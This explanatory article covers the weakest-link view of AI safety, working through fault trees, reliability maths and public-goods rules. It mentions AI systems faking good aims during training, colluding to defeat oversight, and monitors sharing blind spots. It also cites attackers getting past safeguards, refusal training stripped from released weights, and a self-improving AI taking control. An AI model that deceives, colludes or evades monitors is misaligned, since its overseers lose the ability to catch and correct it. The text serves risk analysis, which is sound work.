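# Weakest-link structure and complementarity of AI safety interventions

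## The claim that AI safety is only as good as its least guarded route

The weakest-link view of AI safety is the claim that protection against an AI catastrophe is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Advanced AI could lead to catastrophe by several routes. A system might pursue aims that nobody gave it; a terrorist might use an obedient system to build a weapon; companies or states in a race might hand over control to systems nobody has checked. If any one of these routes is enough to cause a catastrophe, closing one does little good while another remains open. Engineers reason this way about chains, and economists about certain shared goods. In AI safety, the idea bears mostly on how to divide money and careers among research on the behaviour of AI systems, biosecurity, and regulation and treaties, and on whether the value of each depends on progress in the others.

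Suppose a company has solved misalignment, the problem of AI systems behaving against the intentions of the people who build or use them. Its new model has no hidden aims and does what its user asks. The company publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the system), so anybody can run a copy. A member of a doomsday cult downloads one, removes the training that made it refuse dangerous requests, and asks for help with a pandemic pathogen. The model helps, because it is aligned with its user's intentions.

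Most of this has some basis in fact. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, say it wanted to bring about the end of the world. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing harmless drugs, rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it, and had 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that developers cannot recall model weights after release and that outsiders can then remove the safeguards more easily. The least certain part is how much the model helps. On evidence up to the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues found it hard to tell how far equipment, regulated materials and difficult laboratory work still hold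 novices back. One trial on harmless stand-in tasks had found that a model without safeguards helped substantially, while earlier trials had found little or no help.

How much alignment work improves the chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on the risk from misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment had a 20% chance of causing catastrophe before the work, that misuse has a 50% chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and solving misalignment completely raises it to 50%. If the risk from misuse were only 5%, the same research would raise the chance from 76% to 95%, nearly twice the gain. If misuse were certain to cause catastrophe, even a complete solution to misalignment would make no difference to the chance.

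These figures assume that alignment work doesn't change the risk of misuse, but it could raise or lower that risk. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power artificial superintelligence will confer, whether or not a system goes rogue, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, alignment work raises one factor in the product and lowers the other. A reader replying to the online post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is more hopeful, suggesting that whoever controls an instruction-following system could tell it to align itself with the combined goals of humanity, and that others might join that alliance rather than act alone. The reader grants that it would help if outsiders found it hard to keep up with a well-funded alliance.

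### The main routes

Bengio and colleagues, guided by more than 100 experts, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from everyday unreliability to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The two systemic risks, which come from wide deployment across society, are upheaval in the labour market and damage to people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Most of these harms fall well short of catastrophe, and the clearest candidates for causing one are biological attack and loss of control.

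This classification treats failed governance as a difficulty in managing all the risks, not as a separate category, because developers have reasons to withhold important information and competition rewards speed over care. Hendrycks and colleagues instead give competition and careless organisations their own categories.

| Route in plain words | Bengio and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
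| People use AI to kill or oppress on a large scale | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| AI systems slip out of human control | Malfunctions (loss of control) | Rogue AIs |
| An organisation causes an accident, or loses a dangerous system to thieves | No heading of its own | Organisational risks |
| Competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems | No heading of its own; a difficulty of risk management | AI race |
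| Society comes to depend on AI and gradually loses the ability to steer | Systemic risks, in part | AI race, in part |

Other lists use finer categories. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in January 2026, separates the dangers of autonomous AI from misuse, and divides misuse into destruction and the seizure of power. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* lists the three headings.

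The rows also overlap. Bengio and colleagues say that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and their account of loss of control includes cases where someone deliberately directs a system to undermine control. Competition may not kill anyone directly, but it gives each company a reason to spend less on guarding the other routes.

The routes are still worth keeping apart because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment work through different mechanisms, so different barriers matter for each. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may stop the cultist, but it does nothing about a developer who skips safety tests to beat a rival to market.

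When several barriers guard the same route, an attacker has to get past all of them. For example, a developer can train its model to refuse, the DNA firm can screen, and health authorities can watch for outbreaks. This is defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines as having multiple protections so that safety can survive the failure of some. Engineers call this a parallel structure. Separate routes form a series structure, in which one failure is enough for the whole system to fail.

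### Some economics, by way of a stairwell

A lamp in the shared stairwell of a block of flats lights the steps for every tenant, whether or not they paid for it, and one tenant's use leaves no less light for the next. Economists call this a public good. Protection against an AI catastrophe is a global public good, since nobody can sell it to paying customers and exclude the rest of the world. Public goods invite free-riding. A tenant free-rides when she gives nothing, or less than she otherwise would, because she expects her neighbours to pay for the lamp. If enough tenants do this, they won't raise the money to buy it.

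The marginal return is what one more unit of money or work adds. The first lamp may prevent a broken leg, while the sixth adds little safety and raises the electricity bill. Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with a lamp and a reliable power supply. They are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable. For example, a lamp is less useful to tenants who all carry good torches.

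For dividing a budget, complements and substitutes are defined precisely by marginal returns. Let S(x, y) be the chance of survival when x is the amount of work on one route and y the amount on another. The marginal return on x, written ∂S/∂x, is the rate at which S rises with x. The two kinds of work are complements if increasing y raises this return (∂²S/∂x∂y > 0) and substitutes if increasing y lowers it (∂²S/∂x∂y < 0). If ∂²S/∂x∂y is zero, neither affects the return on the other. For smooth functions, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so if work against misuse raises the return on alignment work, alignment work also raises the return on work against misuse. In the invented example, the two were complements because cutting the risk of misuse from 50% to 5% raised the value of solving misalignment from 10 percentage points to 19.

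### The argument, step by step

With these terms the weakest-link view becomes a chain of five claims. Beside each stand the sections that test it.

| Claim | Where the test comes |
|---|---|
| Each route is sufficient for catastrophe if nothing blocks it. | Are the routes to AI catastrophe strict weakest links? |
| Safety therefore needs a block on every route. | Series and parallel safeguards; Are the routes to AI catastrophe strict weakest links? |
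| So the return on blocking one route depends on the state of the others. | Weakest link, weaker link, sum and best shot; How to divide a budget when survival is a product |
| So a neglected route becomes the bottleneck, the one whose weakness limits the whole. | Choosing where to work when the bottleneck is unknown; Neglectedness when problems are complements; Safety programmes undone by a neglected pathway |
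| So effort should be balanced across the routes, and funders should coordinate. | Increasing returns and the case for concentrating effort; Free-riding and coordination failure in weakest-link games; Who pays for AI safety work and how funders coordinate |

The claim that one unguarded route is enough for catastrophe is strongest for misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause devastation. This can happen without malice. If a single research team wrongly decides that publishing a risky biological model is worth it, the caution of all the other teams does not prevent the release. But a route is sufficient only if nothing blocks it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a civilisation-scale catastrophe requires both a powerful enough mechanism and a failure of the safeguards, and that even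 a widespread disaster might leave enough people, knowledge and institutions to recover. For loss of control, experts disagree about whether the route exists at all. Some of those cited by Bengio and colleagues think it could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. If the sceptics are right, this route needs little guarding, and leaving it alone would not make AI less safe.

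If any one route is enough for disaster, it follows almost by logic alone that every route must be blocked. However, one piece of work may guard two routes, and partial success on one may make up for a shortfall on another. For instance, a tool that reliably revealed an AI system's aims would be a technical achievement, and it would also make it much easier for a company under pressure to decide whether to deploy the system.

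Interdependence among safety interventions is weak evidence that the least guarded route is the bottleneck. A route can receive little attention because it is unlikely, or because ordinary institutions already guard it well. For AI tools built for biology, Bengio and colleagues cite one survey of 375 tools in which only 3% had any safeguards, and another study in which 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, with 61.5% of that group fully open source. These figures show neglect, but whether the tools are the bottleneck depends on whether someone who has one can also get the materials and do the laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report disagreement about that. A funder who relied on the 3% figure alone might pay for safeguards on a route that is already blocked at a later step.

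Complementarity implies balanced spending across routes only if the first million spent on a route achieves at least as much as the second. If a research programme achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size, spreading money evenly could leave every programme too small to work.

### Soares's list

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, stated a stark version of this view. He thought that most possible outcomes end in ruin and that survival is a small target, though people kept assuming he believed the reverse. On his view ruin is disjunctive, meaning that any one of many failures would cause it, so survival requires avoiding them all. He put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) above 90% within our lifetimes.

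The first half of his list of things that must go right concerns the state of the world. There must be some way to use an early, limited system to keep others from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation also needs time, so it must either be years ahead of everyone else or have only cautious rivals, and no government can wreck the attempt by intervening clumsily. The second half concerns the technical work. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, largely without a real system to study. Their organisation must be able to tell true solutions from false ones under great pressure, and it must avoid splits and leaks that would spread the technology.

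Soares left misuse off the list on purpose, because he thought that if humanity cleared all these hurdles, the people in charge would probably be reasonable enough to make the remaining risks moderate. In the case of the company and the cultist, he would presumably say that a world able to solve alignment would not publish those weights. So although his list is good evidence that many things can fail on the way to a safe system, it is rather poor evidence that misuse is an equal link in the chain. He also noticed a pattern that matters for any funder, which is that technical researchers know their own field is in a bad state but imagine that the policy side is under control, while policy people imagine the same about the technical side.

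He also conceded that some of the requirements trade off against each other. A good enough technical solution might remove the need for well-run teams or worldwide coordination. To that extent the requirements are substitutes, and weakness in one need not be fatal.

Soares also conceded that the requirements are correlated, chiefly through humanity's general competence, which makes the chance of survival higher than the product of the separate chances. If there were ten requirements, each with an even chance of being met, the probability of survival would be about 0.1% if they were independent, but 50% if they all depended on a single factor and succeeded or failed together. The correlation gave Soares little reassurance because he rated humanity's competence low, citing the American government's response to COVID-19, which included a ban on private testing.

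## Series and parallel safeguards

Soares's requirements form a series structure, because failing any one of them means ruin. Reliability engineers, who calculate how often systems built from fallible parts break down, write pᵢ for the chance that part i works. If the parts fail independently of each other, a series structure survives with probability

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A parallel structure fails only if every part fails, so its survival probability is

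S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A system of two parts that each work 80% of the time works 64% of the time if the parts are in series and 96% of the time if they are in parallel. With ten such parts, the series system works only 11% of the time, while the parallel system fails about once in ten million times.

### A fault tree for two routes

Engineers use fault trees to represent systems that combine series and parallel structures. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of the method to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A fault tree begins with the disaster, called the top event, and traces it back through logic gates to basic events, which have no causes inside the tree. The output of an OR gate occurs if any one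 of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do (*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, 2025). Since the gates track failures, a series structure appears as an OR gate and a parallel structure as an AND gate.

For AI risk, with two routes in series and two parallel safeguard layers on each, the tree looks like this:

```
AI catastrophe (OR)
├── Misuse succeeds (AND)
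│   ├── M1: the model fails to refuse
│   └── M2: DNA screening fails
└── Loss of control occurs (AND)
    ├── L1: alignment training fails
    └── L2: monitoring fails
```

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two, {M1, M2} and {L1, L2}. If only M1 and L1 happen, there is no catastrophe, because screening still stops the misuse and monitoring still catches the rogue system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests using minimal cut sets to decide which pathways to quantify and guard first.

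Suppose that each layer fails 20% of the time, independently, and that catastrophe follows whenever both layers on a route fail. Each route then fails 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and the chance that neither route fails is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.2%.

| Arrangement | Misuse route fails | Loss-of-control route fails | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers on each route | 4% | 4% | 92.2% |
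| DNA screening removed | 20% | 4% | 76.8% |
| Third layer added against misuse | 0.8% | 4% | 95.2% |
| Layers on the same route always fail together | 20% | 20% | 64% |

Removing a layer lowers the chance of survival by 15 percentage points, while adding one raises it by only 3. More layers against misuse would add even less, because the 4% chance of loss of control caps survival at 96%. Removing DNA screening also makes {M1} a minimal cut set, so the model's refusals become a single point of failure.

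The 4% needs a unit, such as per attack. If it is the chance that one attack gets through, the chance of stopping ten independent attacks is only 66%, because the attacks form a series in which every one has to fail. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have succeeded just under 7% of the time, which sounds much safer. But they probably aren't independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of an attacker whose first 100 failures inform the 101st attempt, and warns that treating the attempts as independent and alike would underestimate the risk of an eventual breach.

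### Which part to improve

In 1969 the statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed measuring the importance of a part by how much the whole system's survival rises when that part becomes slightly more reliable. As Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, explains, this is the partial derivative ∂S/∂pᵢ, with the reliability of every other part held constant. Differentiating the two survival formulas gives:

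- Series: ∂S/∂pᵢ = the product of the other parts' reliabilities = S / pᵢ
- Parallel: ∂S/∂pᵢ = the product of the other parts' failure rates = (1 − S) / (1 − pᵢ)

In series, S is the same for every part, so the part with the smallest pᵢ has the greatest importance. In parallel, the most reliable part has the greatest importance because its 1 − pᵢ is smallest. If one part works 90% of the time and another 60%, the weaker part has an importance of 0.9 in series and the stronger has 0.6. In parallel, the weaker part has 0.1 and the stronger has 0.4. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) extends both results to a part that stands in series or in parallel with a larger module.

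The counterintuitive parallel result follows from how often each layer makes a difference. According to PTC's *Birnbaum Importance Measure*, a part's Birnbaum importance can also be read as the probability that the system is in a state where the part is critical. In a parallel structure, a layer is critical when every other layer has already failed. The layer that works 90% of the time is therefore critical 40% of the time, because its backup fails that often, while the poorer layer is critical only during the 10% of the time when the better one fails.

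For the AI tree, this suggests working on the weaker route and, within that route, on the stronger layer. The advice about layers is much less solid than the advice about routes. Birnbaum's measure compares equal steps in reliability, and PTC cautions that the ranking helps when improving each part takes the same effort. Raising a layer from 90% to 95% halves its failures and is probably harder than raising one from 60% to 65%, which removes only an eighth of them. Halving either layer's failures halves the route's failure rate, so neither layer is preferable on that comparison. In series, the weaker part is still the better one to improve. Halving the failures of the 60% part raises survival from 54% to 72%, while halving those of the 90% part raises it only to 57%.

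The same derivatives show which kinds of safety work are complements and which are substitutes. In the four-layer example, making the model's refusals ten percentage points more reliable raises overall survival by 1.9 points. Without DNA screening, the same improvement would raise it by 9.6 points, so the two layers against misuse are strong substitutes. Without monitoring on the other route, it would raise it by 1.6 points, so refusals and monitoring are complements, as the weakest-link view predicts, but weak ones. When the routes are already fairly well guarded, how well one is guarded has little effect on the value of work on another.

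### Layers that fail together

All this arithmetic assumes that the layers fail independently. If two layers each fail with probability q, and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each layer fails with probability q = 20%, a correlation of only 0.25 between layers doubles a route's failure rate from 4% to 8%, and overall survival falls from 92.2% to 84.6%. Soares was right that correlation among his requirements raises the chance of meeting them all. But correlation among backups lowers the chance of survival, because a second layer helps only when the first has failed, and correlation makes the second more likely to fail in those cases.

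Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input and output filters and other monitors, though attackers still succeed at a high rate. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended "multiple independent and overlapping layers" and compared them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. Those measures work by different mechanisms, so a virus that evades the vaccine is no more likely to pass through a mask. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls the same case for an AI system a barrier argument. For example, a developer might argue that human review will catch harmful output if the automated filters fail. That argument needs evidence that the reviewers and the filters don't miss the same things.

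Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine this problem for alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They begin with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they still fail together 10% of the time, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be safer than all ten.

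They then take seven actual techniques and ask, for each, whether it would have a non-negligible chance of failing under seven conditions. The method is reasoned judgement informed by the literature, with no new experiments. The conditions, with a short name for each, are that:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or lost performance (cost);
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly (jumps);
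- systems learn early in training to fake good aims (deception);
- AI systems cooperate to defeat oversight (collusion);
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas (spillover);
- checking a piece of work is hardly easier than producing it (checking);
- behaviour learned in alignment training turns dangerous in new situations (generalisation).

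| Technique | How it works | Conditions it withstands, in Dung and Mai's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer | Cost, collusion |
| AI feedback | Another AI system rates the answers by written principles | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to outperform it | Cost |
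| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | All except deception and generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Deception, spillover, checking, generalisation; jumps and collusion are unclear |
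| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results | Jumps, spillover, checking |

The paper contradicts itself on iterated amplification because its table marks the technique as not at risk of deception or collusion, but its text lists both as dangers.

The techniques that are cheapest to adopt share the most weaknesses. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have five of the seven weaknesses in common, and the last two have identical profiles. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a shared training method, in which developers first train a model on a lot of text and then adjust its behaviour. If a company used all three and its models learned early to fake good aims, all three layers of protection might fail for that one reason. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid more of the shared weaknesses,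 but companies in a race are unlikely to pay for such expensive techniques. Debate and representation engineering look like the best affordable pair, because each covers nearly all of the other's weaknesses. Both could still fail because of generalisation problems, and nobody has shown debate working inside a leading general-purpose model.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways. This can be right if, for instance, the existing layer fails 20% of the time. Adding a layer that fails 10% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, means both fail 10% of the time. With an independent layer that fails 40% of the time, both fail only 8% of the time.

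Their table doesn't measure correlation, however. Two techniques that share five weaknesses may rarely fail together if the conditions that trigger those weaknesses are rare, while a single shared weakness could be disastrous if its condition is common. They also analyzed only methods for building aligned systems, leaving out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which are the layers most likely to fail for different reasons. The table is a good reason to distrust a stack of similar training methods, but a much weaker reason to doubt that DNA screening adds something to a model's refusals.

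Software experiments have directly measured how often separately written programs fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, varying the agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed an entry test each ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

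The backups were still well worth having. When Ron and colleagues let three programs decide by majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of possible trios never failed. So failures can be correlated strongly enough to invalidate the independence formula while backups still provide most of their benefit. But the experiment used random inputs. An attacker would search for inputs on which all the programs fail, so the average understates the risk from attacks.

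Shared errors also matter when one AI system checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes were more correlated among models from the same developer, and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Replacing a monitor with a better model may therefore make monitoring more reliable but less independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the point to software that similar models write, review and test. The first model introduces a flaw because of a blind spot they all share, the second misses it, and the third never tests for it.

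### Published fault trees for AI

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for one route to catastrophe, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself and takes control from humanity. Six conditions must all hold: such a takeoff is possible, somebody builds the initial system, containment fails, humans fail to give the system safe goals, the system does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals. Preventing any one of the six is therefore enough to prevent this catastrophe, whereas any one failure on Soares's list is fatal. Even if the conditions were independent and each 80% likely, all six would hold only 26% of the time. However, no funder can change some of the conditions, such as whether a takeoff is possible.

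Barrett and Baum were unsure which gates to draw lower in the tree. They list four kinds of safety measure that designers might build into the initial system, including safe goals, goals that stay stable as the system improves, and openness to correction during takeoff. If any one measure is sufficient, the four are in parallel. But safe goals may be useless if they don't stay stable, in which case the measures are in series and all are necessary. Barrett and Baum marked the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure fails independently 20% of the time, the set fails 0.16% of the time in parallel and 59% of the time in series, so knowing which gate is right matters more than any plausible refinement of the 20% figure.

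They say much the same uncertainty could be handled by assigning a probability to each possible gate, but they put no numbers on any part of the tree. Their account of containment shows how easy it is to confuse the gates. They write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail or if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then restate this as requiring both to fail. If each fails independently 20% of the time, the failure rate is 36% under the first version and 4% under the second.

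More recent work offers methods for building such models. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrowed methods from nuclear power and aerospace to produce a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Jackson and colleagues explain that the workbook guides assessors from a system's characteristics to possible harms to society, and records risk in bands, along with the assumptions behind each estimate. Their own paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on whether fault trees or one of several alternatives would best suit a given AI risk.

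Jackson and colleagues also find that most current models assume independence, and that this is "rarely justified". A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so one improvement in AI can weaken two barriers together. Modelling this dependence properly is laborious because the number of possible correlations grows quickly. The four-layer tree has six pairs of basic events, and a model with ten parameters has 45.

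Some hazards don't fit on a fault tree. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considered fault trees but turned to other methods, including one for finding dangers that build up gradually through variations in ordinary practice. If the people who approve an AI system's actions each check a little less carefully every month, oversight can disappear without any layer failing at a particular moment, so there is no basic event to put on the tree.

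A fault tree can also omit whole routes to catastrophe. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a selection of scenarios. In a series structure, omitting a route can make the estimated survival probability too high but never too low. The 92.2% in the worked example is therefore an upper bound, given its assumptions, and any third route would lower it.

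## Weakest link, weaker link, sum and best shot

A fault tree shows how the parts of a defence combine, regardless of who builds them. Economists arrived at similar structures by asking who contributes what to a public good. They had usually assumed that contributions add up. If one tenant gives £9 towards a stairwell lamp and another gives £1, they have £10 to spend, and they would still have £10 if they swapped amounts.

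In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a public good whose level depends on the smallest contribution. Brooks retells his example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Anarchia is a low-lying island threatened by a rising sea, and each islander builds a dike along his own stretch of shore. The sea floods the whole island once it comes over the lowest dike, so if one islander builds nine metres high and his neighbour builds one metre high, both have one metre of protection.

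Hirshleifer used the term "social composition function" for the formula that turns separate contributions into a total. A plainer name is aggregation rule. If the contributions are g₁, g₂, …, gₙ and the total is G, the three basic rules are:

- Sum: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- Weakest link: G = the smallest of g₁, g₂, …, gₙ
- Best shot: G = the largest of g₁, g₂, …, gₙ

Contributions of 9 and 1 give 10 under sum, 1 under weakest link and 9 under best shot. Best shot suits a search for a cure, where the strongest research team makes the breakthrough and everyone benefits.

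Brooks doubts that even the island obeys the weakest-link rule. Suppose it is square and two people own half each. The more nervous owner can stay dry whatever his neighbour does by walling in his own half, which takes as much dike as three sides of the island. The neighbour can use the inner wall and needs only two more sides. Together they build five sides, while a shared dike would need four, so cooperation still saves money, but neither depends on the other for survival. Brooks finds similar exceptions in other standard examples. Wartime convoys were supposed to move at the speed of the slowest ship, but they left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* was fast enough to cross most of the Atlantic alone.

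The weakest-link argument for AI safety also depends on whether each party can protect itself when others don't. A bank can harden its own computers against AI-assisted attacks even if other banks don't. A country would probably find it harder to keep out an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody controls, so the argument is most plausible for harms of that kind.

### Weaker links and better shots

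Arce and Sandler (2001) argue in *Transnational public goods* that the extreme rules are uncommon among real international problems. Following a 1993 paper by the economist Richard Cornes, they prefer milder versions. Under a weaker-link rule, an extra unit helps most when added to the smallest contribution, but adding to larger ones still helps. Their examples include pest control and protection against computer viruses. Under a better-shot rule, an extra unit helps most when added to the largest contribution, but smaller contributions still help. They cite the polio vaccines, since having both Salk's and Sabin's was better than having only one.

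In their first numerical example of a weaker link, two countries enjoy a benefit of 2 when one has supplied one unit and the other none. A second unit from the contributing country raises the benefit to 3, while a first unit from the other country raises it to 4. In their better-shot example, the benefit starts at 4 and rises to 7 if the contributing country supplies a second unit, but to 6 if the other country supplies its first.

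Weaker-link contributions can be substitutes, although Arce and Sandler say that weaker links resemble complements. In their second weaker-link example, a country's first unit is worth 3 if the other country has supplied nothing, but only 1 if the other has already supplied one unit. The contributions are substitutes over that range, even though the smaller one always has the higher return.

Diminishing returns alone can produce a weaker-link structure. If the total is √g₁ + √g₂, the smaller contribution has the higher marginal return, but neither contribution affects the return to the other. So a funder may find that money achieves more in a small field than in a large one even when the two fields are not complements.

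Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, proposes his own rule for cases between the sum and the weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. The rule is the sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. With weights of 1 and 0.5, contributions of 9 and 1 make 5.5, and a unit added to the lower contribution is worth twice a unit added to the higher one. The same would be true if the contributions were 9 and 8. That seems wrong for a dike or a safety programme, where a large gap should matter more than a small one.

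### One formula for all the rules

A formula that does respond to the size of the gap appears in Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's are positive weights that let one contribution matter more than another of the same size. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how far a large contribution can make up for a small one. When ρ and every weight are 1, the formula is the plain sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the total approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises towards plus infinity, it approaches the largest. Economists call this the constant-elasticity formula because, for any given ρ, the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the same at every level of contributions. For ρ below 1, a higher elasticity means one contribution can more easily replace another.

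If the weights are equal and add up to 1, the formula becomes a family of averages. With two contributions, each weight is ½. Setting ρ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which for 9 and 1 is 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean, √(9 × 1) = 3, as ρ approaches 0. The table shows the effect of adding one unit to either contribution.

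| ρ | Average | 9 and 1 | Lower raised: 9 and 2 | Higher raised: 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum (weakest link) | 1 | 2 (gain 1) | 1 (no gain) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 3.27 (gain 1.47) | 1.82 (gain 0.02) |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 3 | 4.24 (gain 1.24) | 3.16 (gain 0.16) |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 5 | 5.5 (gain 0.5) | 5.5 (gain 0.5) |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 6.40 | 6.52 (gain 0.12) | 7.11 (gain 0.70) |
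| +∞ | Maximum (best shot) | 9 | 9 (no gain) | 10 (gain 1) |

The gain from helping the lower contribution is greater under the harmonic and geometric means than under the strict minimum. A stricter rule therefore doesn't always make it more valuable to help the weaker side. What it does is widen the ratio between the two returns. The marginal return on contribution i is

∂G/∂gᵢ = βᵢ(G/gᵢ)^(1−ρ)

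so with equal weights the return on the lower contribution is (9/1)^(1−ρ) times the return on the higher one. That is 1 for the arithmetic mean, 9 for the geometric and 81 for the harmonic. If a unit costs the same on either side, this ratio is what a funder needs to know. Had the contributions been 9 and 8, the ratio for the harmonic mean would have been less than 1.3.

Two values of ρ matter for the argument about AI, 1 and 0. Differentiating the marginal return again shows that ∂²G/∂g₁∂g₂ has the same sign as 1 − ρ, so within this family contributions are complements when ρ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When ρ is 0 or less, a single contribution of zero makes G zero. When ρ is between 0 and 1, G can still be positive; at ρ = ½, for example, contributions of 9 and 0 give G = 2.25. Work on one route can thus make work on another more valuable even when neither is indispensable.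 The claim that every route must be blocked requires a ρ of 0 or less, which is a stronger assumption than complementarity.

The series structure of the fault tree corresponds to ρ = 0, because the survival probability for two independent routes, p₁p₂, is the square of the geometric mean of p₁ and p₂. Squaring changes the size of the gains but not which route is better to improve. Independent routes are therefore weaker links rather than strict weakest links. If they have survival probabilities of 90% and 60%, overall survival is 54%, and making the safer route perfectly safe would raise it to 60%. Under a strict weakest-link rule, survival would be 60% from the start, and work on the safer route would add nothing. For probabilities, that rule is correct only if the safer route never fails unless the other one also fails.

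Parallel layers, for their part, are better shots, since by Birnbaum's measure a small gain in reliability is worth more on the stronger layer.

Probabilities also provide a common unit. Two dikes can be compared in metres, but there is no obvious sense in which nine units of alignment research exceed one unit of DNA screening. Comparing dollars doesn't work either, because a dollar may buy far more protection in one field than in the other. The smallest contribution is well defined only once someone has converted the work on each route into a chance of survival, and most of the disagreement about AI risk is about that conversion.

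### Contributors and tasks

The links on Hirshleifer's island are people, while those in the argument about AI are tasks, such as preventing misuse or keeping AI systems under control. The two claims lead to different conclusions, though people often treat them as the same.

Let gᵢₖ be the amount that contributor i spends on task k. The total spent on a task is

Tₖ = g₁ₖ + g₂ₖ + … + gₙₖ

and on the strict version of the AI argument safety equals the smallest Tₖ. Within each task, the contributions here simply add up. If every contributor can pay for only one task, and each task has only one contributor, the smallest Tₖ is also the smallest contribution, and Hirshleifer's rule applies. Otherwise the two can differ greatly.

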